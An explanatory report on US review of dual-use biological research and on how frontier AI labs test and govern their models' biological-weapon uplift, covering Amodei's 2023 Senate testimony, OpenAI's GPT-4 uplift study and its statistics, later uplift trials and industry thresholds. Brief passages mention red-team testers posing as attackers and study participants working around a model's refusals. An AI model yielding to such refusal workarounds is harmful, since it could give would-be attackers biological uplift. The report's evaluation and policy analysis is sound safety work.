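# What frontier AI labs have said about government oversight of AI biological risk

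## How the United States reviews dual-use biological research, and where AI falls

Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) have told governments that these models could help people make biological weapons. In June 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require checks on online orders of synthetic DNA. The signatories warned that AI might make it easier for people who want biological weapons to gain the knowledge they have lacked, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

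Biologists faced a similar problem before AI companies did. Some of their experiments produce knowledge that could help both a vaccine maker and an attacker, and since 2012 the US government has had a policy for reviewing such experiments when it funds them. The White House has rewritten the rules several times, most recently in July 2026, but they have never covered AI companies working with their own money.

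### What the terms mean

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate biological research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), formally defines it as work that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. For an outcome to be "reasonably anticipated", experts in the field must see a non-trivial likelihood of it, though they need not be confident it will happen. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

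A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is one altered so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, and so could start a pandemic. The 2024 definition also includes changes that overcome existing immunity. It excludes pathogens as they occur in nature, however dangerous.

People often call work that produces a PEPP "gain of function", but that term is much broader. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that in biology it refers to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. The term therefore includes a lot of research that is not high risk, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out.

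Knowing how a bird flu virus could come to spread between mammals helps people prepare for that virus, but it could also help someone make it. In 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on altered H5N1 viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in influenza research. The US government's biosecurity advisory board at first recommended withholding details of the methods. A World Health Organization panel supported full publication because of its value to public health, and the journals did not follow the board's initial advice. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, recounts the dispute.

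Scientists still disagree about whether such experiments are worth doing. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) summarizes the literature. Many virologists argue that the work, done under strict protocols, helps them understand viral evolution and vaccines. Critics answer that the risk is unacceptable even under strict protocols, and that safer substitutes could provide many of the benefits. Virologists reply that the substitutes often don't show how the real virus behaves.

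### A review under the 2024 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) listed 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, and required federal agencies to search their own portfolios for projects that matched both lists. A companion policy of 2014 covered oversight by research institutions, and a 2017 framework covered potential pandemic pathogens. OSTP intended the 2024 policy to replace all three from May 6, 2025. The 2024 policy also expanded the list of agents and toxins from 15 to 91, according to CITI Program, a provider of research training.

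The 2024 policy sorts research into two categories. A project falls into Category 1 if it involves a listed agent, experts can reasonably anticipate one of nine listed outcomes, and reviewers then judge that the work is DURC. The listed agents are those that federal law already regulates as "select agents", plus nearly everything in the top two risk groups used by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent, harder to detect or more resistant to treatment. Category 2 is for PEPPs. It has no fixed list of agents, and applies to any pathogen that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, or that the experiment might make capable of this.

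A review was to run as follows:

1. The scientist leading the project compares the proposal with the agents and outcomes, and tells the funding agency about a possible match.
2. If the agency finds the science good enough to consider funding, it notifies the scientist's institution. A review committee there, with at least five members, decides whether the project belongs in either category. Members with a stake in the project stand aside.
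3. The committee and the scientist weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a risk mitigation plan. The institution has 90 days from its decision to send the plan to the agency.
4. For Category 1 the agency itself decides whether the potential benefits justify the risks. A Category 2 project goes up to a panel at department level, whose members do not report to the head of the office that would pay. The panel must find, among other things, that no safer method would answer the same question equally well.
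5. The experiments in question start only once the agency has approved the plan. The scientist then reports every year, or every six months for Category 2, and the committee revisits the plan at least annually. If an unexpected result brings a project into either category, the scientist stops that work and calls in the committee.

A risk mitigation plan covers both how scientists do the research and how they communicate it. The 2012 policy gives the more concrete list of possible measures: changing the experimental design, tightening biosafety or security, testing whether existing medicines work against the new agent, and deciding where, when and how widely to communicate the results. If such measures are not enough, the agency can classify the research, withhold funding, or ask the researchers to redact a paper.

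The 2024 rules are also enforced through funding. An institution that ignores them can lose its funding for the project and future funding for its other life-sciences work, but it faces no fine or criminal charge. In *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties. The select agent rules are a partial exception, but they cover only the possession, use and transfer of certain agents and toxins.

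It is hard to say how well all this would have worked. The Center for Health Security called the 2024 policy a strong step. Gillum and colleagues heard from 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff at a single invited workshop in October 2024, before the policy was due to start. Participants supported the policy's aims but found the text ambiguous, and some said they did not know how to apply it. Their responses are evidence about the drafting, not about results. But unclear drafting does the most damage at the first step of review, which depends on scientists recognizing that the text covers their work.

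### What the 2024 policy asked of computer work and private money

In silico research is biological research done wholly on computers, including building and using AI models. The 2024 policy addresses it in one paragraph of its voluntary guidance for research outside the policy's scope. OSTP encouraged institutions to oversee in silico work that could produce a model someone could use to directly design a PEPP, or a new agent or toxin. It suggested that they assess whether to do the research at all, and plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly. The guidance applied "regardless of funding source", but no institution was required to follow it, even for federally funded research.

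For laboratory work, agencies were to require institutions that take federal funds to attest that they also oversee their privately funded Category 1 and 2 research, where the agencies had the legal authority to require this. Organizations with no federal life-sciences funding were only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar.

### Executive Order 14292 and the 2026 policy

On May 5, 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order gave OSTP 120 days to "revise or replace" the policy. It also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, and for a strategy on research done without federal funding.

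The order's text does not repeal the 2024 policy, though many accounts, including those of Gillum and colleagues and the National Academies, describe the policy as "rescinded". NIH, the main agency that was to apply the policy, stopped doing so two days after the order. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), it declared that the order's definitions superseded its own implementation of the policy, and it withdrew the notice that would have applied the policy to its grantees. No other agency had issued guidance by May 9, according to the Congressional Research Service. The University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* page lists the federal policy as "Under Review as of May 5, 2025", which is about right, because the policy still existed but was awaiting a replacement.

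OSTP approved the successor, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The new policy expressly replaces the 2024 policy and bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent properties that make it more dangerous. The category covers work on a biological agent that aims at, causes or runs a substantial risk of causing one of seven outcomes, and that could have seriously harmful consequences for society. The seven outcomes closely track the 2012 experiment types, but the new policy drops the list of agents. The harmful consequences can include an information hazard, the risk that publishing true information helps someone do harm.

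Research that might fall into the banned category is called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and is still eligible for funding after review. Much as before, the scientist attests in writing, and an institutional committee prepares the risk assessment and the risk mitigation plan. A single independent body for the whole government now advises the funding agency. Under the earlier policies, the mitigation plan could allow a dangerous experiment to go ahead with precautions, but now it must ensure that the experiment does not happen. The penalties are firmer, with up to five years' exclusion from federal life-sciences funding, and the new independent body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists declare that their work raises no concern.

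Some infectious disease experts object that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, as Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports. The new process was also slow to start. In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed potential dangerous gain-of-function research as on hold until the agency wrote its own requirements.

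The 2026 policy covers proposals that include plans to make or modify an agent that came out of in silico research, if the agent meets the definitions. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even where scientists use AI models to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. That exception covers research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or individual, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

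OSTP will also convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group no other task, no deadline, and no power to stop a project, although Nextgov described it as a new oversight body that would review the technology's use.

### Should anyone review computational work?

The National Academies workshop took up this question in 2025, mainly as it applies to sharing models and data. The case against a broad review started from the point that a design on a computer is only a hypothesis. According to the National Academies' record, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology argued that designs become a concern as biological agents "only when they are transferred into the physical world". Stuart thought the risk was low for the time being because designs still had to be filtered and tested in a laboratory, and AI tools lacked the data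 for harder tasks such as making a highly transmissible virus. Stuart was judging the tools of 2025 and expected them to improve.

Restrictions can also hinder useful research. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said there are gaps in what scientists know about the H5N1 now circulating in cattle partly because the virus has become so hard to study. EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for one model. Nick Sofroniew, who represented the company, acknowledged that this made the model less useful for developing vaccines.

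People argue for review largely because nobody can take back a model once it is public. The National Academies reported that Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, considered the publication stage "way too late" for a security check, and that journal editors held similar views. Many participants also worried that a dataset or model that is harmless alone could become dangerous when combined with others, so a review that looks at one project at a time would pass every piece. One participant added that even an unreliable design tool would warrant precautions if there were a 50 percent chance that its candidates included something highly concerning.

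Sean Ekins, who owns a drug discovery company, told the workshop about a case from chemistry. For a conference talk, he and his colleagues had used their own AI model to design molecules resembling known toxins. No one assessed the risks and benefits beforehand, and there was no one to ask for an assessment. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," Ekins said. People who wanted the technology for malicious purposes later contacted him, and he turned them away.

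Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-chaired the workshop's committee, judged that only a small share of computational research raises clear DURC or PEPP concerns. According to the National Academies, participants in several sessions discussed a tiered review. Most research would pass quickly, but reviewers would look more closely if the answer was yes to a question such as whether a model could increase virulence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research center, is already extending its DURC and PEPP reviews to computational projects. Its representative, Jim Brase, said the laboratory lacks the tools and policies to make these decisions consistently. He also doubted that tiers of access would hold once anyone outside had a copy of a model.

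Stuart's point about the physical world is a good reason to keep a check at the laboratory, but a weaker argument against having an earlier one as well. The laboratory check in the 2026 policy applies only to institutions that take federal money, which someone planning an attack will not seek.

### Why a frontier lab falls outside

A frontier lab falls outside this system for two reasons, the simpler being that it makes software. Each policy applies to work with a biological agent, and a general-purpose model is not one, even if it could help a user design one. If a federally funded biologist proposes to build a design from a chatbot, the 2026 policy covers the proposal but not the chatbot. The model's developer is responsible for testing it, under capability thresholds that the companies write for themselves. These are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must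 add safeguards or hold back a model.

The lab's funding is also mostly private. Companies are not exempt as such, since the 2024 and 2026 definitions of a research institution both include corporations, and a firm with federal life-sciences grants would have the same duties as a university. A firm without such grants is encouraged to set up equivalent oversight for covered research and cautioned that failing to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". That could concern a company that sells to the government, but only if it does the kind of laboratory work the policy covers. OSTP acknowledges in a footnote that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every US entity will require a further statute, and that an interagency working group is to explore the options for privately funded work.

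## 2023 to early 2024: Amodei's Senate warning and OpenAI's GPT-4 study

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a law that would bind companies like Anthropic. AI companies then had no legal duty to test their models for biological risk, though seven had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House four days earlier. Amodei gave Congress a forecast and a list of requests, with almost no data. Six months later, OpenAI published data from an experiment on the danger he had described, but did not ask the government to do anything.

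### Amodei's testimony

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) divided the risks of AI into short, medium and long term, and focused mostly on the medium term, two to three years away. Biology worried him most. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether language models could help people misuse it. Amodei wrote that some steps in causing harm with biology require specialized knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that the models of 2025 or 2026 would "fill in all the missing pieces", making many more people technically able to carry out a large attack.

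Amodei's written forecast applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out this condition when he summarized the forecast aloud, as the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows. The condition matters for judging the forecast later, because companies did add guardrails.

Amodei based the forecast on the general speed of AI progress. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year. But the testimony has no figure for how much better a model gets at biology as computing grows, so senators had to rely on Anthropic's judgment for that step.

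Senators had to take the study on trust. Amodei described it "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered interested senators a private briefing. He did not give the number of experts, the questions they put to the models, the scoring method or any numerical results. He also did not mention a comparison group that used only the internet, so the testimony contains no measure of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. Amodei wrote that the officials and researchers Anthropic had briefed all found the results "disquieting", but he did not name them.

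Some of this secrecy was reasonable. A list of the dangerous steps a model gets right would be an information hazard, much like the methods sections of the 2011 bird flu papers. But sample sizes and scoring scales are much less sensitive, and OpenAI later published both while withholding its tasks.

### Three requests, and what senators asked

Amodei wanted Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished models on companies' servers, and to hold developers to strict cybersecurity standards. Some companies were already testing their models under the White House commitments, but Amodei suggested a law that would require all new models to pass tests before deployment. Testers would also check models at regular points during training, and they would give priority to national security risks such as biology.

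Finally, Amodei asked for money to improve the tests themselves. He called the science of testing AI systems immature and said it was hard to learn everything a model could do without releasing it widely. He proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the process.

Amodei conceded that standards this strict might cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development", but said this "may be a necessary outcome". Unlike the government's review of risky biology, his tests would also have been mandatory for companies that take no federal money.

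The senators spent much of the hearing on elections, privacy, chips and foreign labor, and none of them asked how Anthropic had done its study. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, came closest when he contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company that, as he recalled from a conversation with Amodei, had given the same job to graduate students. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but thought it more important that the tests could change as people learned which ones worked. When Blumenthal asked about a power to recall models that turn out to be unsafe and a duty to report serious incidents, Amodei supported both.

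Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked where companies make AI chips and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to production. He later asked each witness what Congress should do "right now". Amodei again called for testing. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency should run it, whereas Blumenthal had already concluded that a new one was needed. For biological risks, Amodei told the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

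Another witness, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed that universities set up ethics boards for AI research like those they have for biology and medicine. This was the only proposal that resembled the review of dual-use biology, and it would not have covered companies.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4

On January 31, 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which compared people using the internet alone with people who also had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Amodei's testimony had lacked this kind of comparison. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4.

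Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, each about a different biological agent so that no participant would learn a complete process. A biorisk expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

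OpenAI gave the experts with access to the model a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with access got the standard version, which sometimes refused. All participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents and pass a criminal background check. Their training included the seven kinds of experiment listed in the federal DURC policy, although the policy did not apply to this kind of study.

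| Average gain from access to GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI found no clear effect on speed, perceived difficulty or innovation. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

Several features of the design could have hidden a larger effect. Participants worked alone, in sessions of at most five hours, with a model that could not browse the web or run code. The students who had GPT-4 lost time trying to get around its refusals. The effect could also have been exaggerated, because language models write at length, and answers produced with their help may look more complete even if the person found no more information. OpenAI tested only whether people could find and write down information, not whether they could use it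 in a laboratory.

Amodei had started from the premise that certain steps in bioweapons production involve knowledge that isn't on Google, but OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material its participants found online without AI. OpenAI suggested that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. The two accounts could both be true if they concern different steps, but neither company published enough detail to show whether they do.

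### Why "not significant" is weak evidence of safety

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. A study with few participants can miss a real effect because individual scores vary, which makes the averages of small groups unreliable. Researchers therefore calculate a study's power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size.

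OpenAI had 25 people in each arm. For a two-sided test at the usual 5 percent level and a power of 80 percent, the smallest detectable difference is approximately:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.79

Here d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The study therefore had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for most research on people. If the scores had a standard deviation of two points, GPT-4 would have had to raise the average by about 1.6 points to reach that threshold.

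A real improvement of half a standard deviation would probably matter to anyone worried about biological weapons, but a study of this size would detect it only about 42 percent of the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, OpenAI would have needed about 63 people per arm.

OpenAI's tests differed from this textbook case in two ways. They were one-sided, meaning they could detect only improvement, which lowers the detectable difference to about 0.7 standard deviations. OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons to guard against chance findings. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, each test had to meet a 0.1 percent threshold, which raises the detectable difference to about 1.1 standard deviations.

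According to a footnote in the study, if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the difference "would be statistically significant".

OpenAI acknowledged that the sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". It also wrote that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, although missing a real danger may be far worse. But it kept the number of participants down partly for safety, because every repeat of the experiment exposes more people to dangerous information.

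### The criticism

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The Bonferroni correction suits researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but this study had an obvious main question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus added that a null result from groups of 25 could not rule out an effect. In his view the study should have left readers more worried, especially about experts, who did better with the model on all five tasks.

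Marcus was right about the main question, and OpenAI's footnote supports him, but some of his other arguments are weaker. He compared the lead that experts with GPT-4 had on five tasks to five coin tosses all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the abler experts were in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. He also noted that four of 25 experts with the model succeeded at one task, against one of 25 without it. With five successes among 50 people, at least four would fall in the model group by chance about one time in six. Marcus called for a larger study with a single test fixed in advance, which would provide stronger evidence than a reanalysis. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to him publicly.

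In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) noted that the scoring gave participants no credit for later steps if they missed an early one, so someone who knew most of the answer could score about the same as someone who knew none of it. Walsh also compared the study with one by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which had published its own null result that January. RAND's teams wrote attack plans with or without a chatbot, and the team with the most experience of language models scored almost twice as high as comparable teams, so who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

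Walsh also asked who should do this research. People will suspect a conflict of interest if AI companies pay for studies of their own products, but outside researchers often cannot get the unreleased or unrestricted models they would need. That suspicion appeared in press coverage immediately. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* quoted Gizmodo's view that OpenAI wanted to ease concerns because of pressure from policymakers. OpenAI's decision to print the footnote suggests that reassurance was not its only aim, though the phrase "at most a mild uplift" claimed more than the sample could support.

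OpenAI meant the experiment as a "tripwire", a test that would signal the need for caution and further testing. It was part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, so the company would decide what result would trigger it and how to respond. OpenAI had not yet set a threshold, and wrote that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. In the study, it invited other researchers to help find out but did not ask for a law, a regulator or government testing.

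### How the forecast held up

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026. It is hard to prove wrong, even if no attack occurs, because he predicted a "substantial risk" and only if guardrails were missing. But companies and researchers can test models with the safeguards removed, which comes close to the situation he described.

Anthropic turned on stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls this a precaution, taken because the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic technical background who tried to develop biological weapons. In the company's trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unrestricted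 Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures.

These trials were even smaller than OpenAI's, with eight to ten people per group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Trials that small can reliably detect only a very large effect, about 1.3 standard deviations, and they estimate its size poorly. The trials also measured planning. Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory in 2024, with only eight people and fairly basic procedures. It saw no uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude.

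A much larger laboratory test took place in the summer of 2025, just as the period Amodei had warned about began. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Participants spent eight weeks working without human guidance on tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which the leading AI developers agree on safety practices. It had a seat on the study's advisory board but no authority over the design.

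Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants with AI got further through most procedures, and more of them grew cells successfully (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), though that gap narrowly missed significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

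This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not supply "all the missing pieces" to a novice, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warned against treating the result as a worst case, because participants had taken only a short course in using the models and better models were already appearing.

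By 2026 Anthropic was judging its models against two capability thresholds, which it defines in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. A model with CB-1 capabilities could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", that it had not reached CB-2.

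In June 2026, within the period covered by Amodei's warning, Anthropic also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called the decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that placement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

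The guardrails in Amodei's condition are now part of how Anthropic sells its models. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos.

Amodei was roughly right about when the danger would become serious enough for his own company to act. His stronger claim, that models would supply everything a would-be attacker lacks, remains unproven. The one large laboratory trial is evidence against it for 2025 models, and a model can "meaningfully help" an attacker without supplying "all the missing pieces". Anthropic also made the forecast, set the thresholds and decided when its models had crossed them. In 2023 Amodei had asked for a law to stop companies from releasing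 models on their own judgment alone.

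## 2024 to 2026: the companies' own biosecurity rules compared with dual-use research review

Congress did not pass the testing law that Amodei had asked for, so the companies kept deciding for themselves whether a model was too dangerous to release. They tried to make those decisions more alike through the Frontier Model Forum. Between December 2024 and July 2026, it published nonbinding briefs on how to test models for biological risk, how much to publish, when to add safeguards and which safeguards to consider.

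### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit. In a letter to NIST, the Forum (2024) described its work as identifying best practices, supporting independent research and helping companies share safety information. Its *Response to the Request for Information* (2025), sent to the White House science office, adds that the Forum draws on its member firms' technical expertise. In May 2025, the Forum listed the biological thresholds of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

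Biology specialists from the Frontier Model Forum's member companies work with outside scientists, including some from government, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page. The Forum can recommend a practice, but each company sets its actual commitments in its own safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### How to test and what to publish

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum sorted tests of AI models' biological capabilities by method and by subject. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers can repeat on each new model. In red-team exercises, testers try to get harmful help from a model, often by posing as attackers. Controlled studies compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The subjects include general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge about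 each stage of making a weapon, and a model's ability to carry out such work by itself.

The taxonomy gives developers a shared vocabulary but does not require them to run any of the tests. It also assigns no role to government. Government institutes appear only in an appendix of published tests, which includes a joint US and British test of OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), published in March, recommends three levels of disclosure:

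- **Public:** the research question, general methods, type of participants, main results and limitations.
- **Trusted networks:** detailed methods and analysis, and full accounts of how an attack might unfold. Recipients can include government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets. These stay with the developer and others responsible for managing the risk, including government agencies "when appropriate".

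By this standard, Amodei disclosed too little in his 2023 testimony about how Anthropic had done its study, while OpenAI published most of what belongs at the public level from its GPT-4 study. But the Forum calls its guidelines "general rather than absolute", and they give government agencies no right to demand anything.

How much a company publishes can also depend on its test results. Some experts told the Forum that a developer who claims a model lacks a dangerous ability should be more open than usual, so that others can check the claim. If the tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. This limits information hazards but leaves outsiders least able to check the most serious findings.

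### The core threshold and who applies it

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* identified a threshold that all six companies used with slight variations. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it is "capable of significantly enabling" people or groups "with limited scientific expertise" to "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats".

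Each developer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. The Forum acknowledged that "significant" had no agreed meaning, which made the companies' decisions hard to compare. The companies also measured uplift from different baselines. Anthropic compared a model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available. If the baseline moves forward each year, each new model can seem to add little risk even as the total risk grows. A fixed year avoids this problem, but the Forum thought it might be too inflexible in the long term.

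The Forum wanted developers to respond to a crossed threshold with further risk assessment or stronger safeguards, rather than treat it as a reason to stop a release, partly because an attacker with information would still need a laboratory and materials. It advised developers to combine several kinds of evidence, but did not know which combination would be enough. People from government joined the discussions behind the brief, but government has no role in applying the threshold.

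The companies agreed fully only on thresholds for helping users with little skill. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also had thresholds for helping experts, but these differed more. OpenAI's applied to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, while Anthropic's applied to help for state programs with moderate resources.

### OpenAI decides not to wait for an incident

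In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI made a firmer promise that it would not release a model that reached its "High" threshold until it was confident that it had reduced the risks enough. It expected upcoming models to reach this threshold, meaning that they could give meaningful help to novices with basic training who wanted to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding what safeguards were sufficient.

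OpenAI makes this decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses the remaining risk and advises top management, with oversight from a board committee. The company consulted the US and British governments' AI testing institutes and worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but gave none of them a veto. It also conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

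OpenAI trained its models to give the general public high-level explanations of biology and withhold details that could help a novice do harm. It was also working on fuller access for vetted institutions. These measures resemble a biologist's risk mitigation plan, except that a funder must approve the biologist's plan.

### Safeguards and AI agents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) lists what a developer can do once a model becomes dangerous. The developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor requests and answers, or restrict who may use the model. It can also help others defend themselves, for example by sharing threat information with companies that sell synthetic DNA.

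All the member companies had published frameworks promising safeguards, and every framework included refusal training and automated monitoring. But the Forum described its list of measures as "not intended to be prescriptive" and did not rank them by effectiveness. It also warned that safeguards on one company's model may become obsolete when another developer trains an equally capable model without them.

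That was one of three reasons the Forum gave for also having protections outside AI companies. The others were that several imperfect layers are less likely to fail together, and that current technical safeguards have limits. Government has a larger role in these protections because only governments can impose export controls or license automated laboratories. The Forum listed both measures as possibilities but did not ask for them.

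It also listed synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check orders and customers, and noted that no law required this screening. In November 2026, the White House announced that recipients of federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from certified suppliers that screen orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, "not necessarily" on AI developers.

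By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was more worried about AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks using other software. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers what happens when an agent operates specialized biological AI, such as programs that help design proteins. A novice might then use tools that once required training, and an expert might develop worse threats than before. The Forum suggested that developers test agents and biological tools together, because each may look safe alone. For higher-risk work, it suggested access limits, logs and human review. It set no requirements, and named governments as one of several groups that should share information and develop standards.

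The White House policy issued eleven days earlier does not cover most purely computational research. So developers who combine AI agents with biological tools face little federal review until someone plans to use federal money to make the result in a laboratory.

### The two systems side by side

The table compares the companies' rules, as the Forum and OpenAI describe them, with the U.S. Government policy of July 2026.

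| | Company rules | US review of high-risk biology |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Tests suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold | An experiment could produce one of seven listed outcomes and seriously harm society |
| Who reviews | The company, sometimes with outside advisers | A committee at the research institution, then an independent federal body; the funding agency decides |
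| At what stage | During training and before release, with monitoring afterward | Before funding, then at least once a year, and whenever the risk changes |
| Who is covered | Companies that adopt such rules, and the users of their models | Scientists who seek or receive federal life-sciences money, and institutions that receive it |
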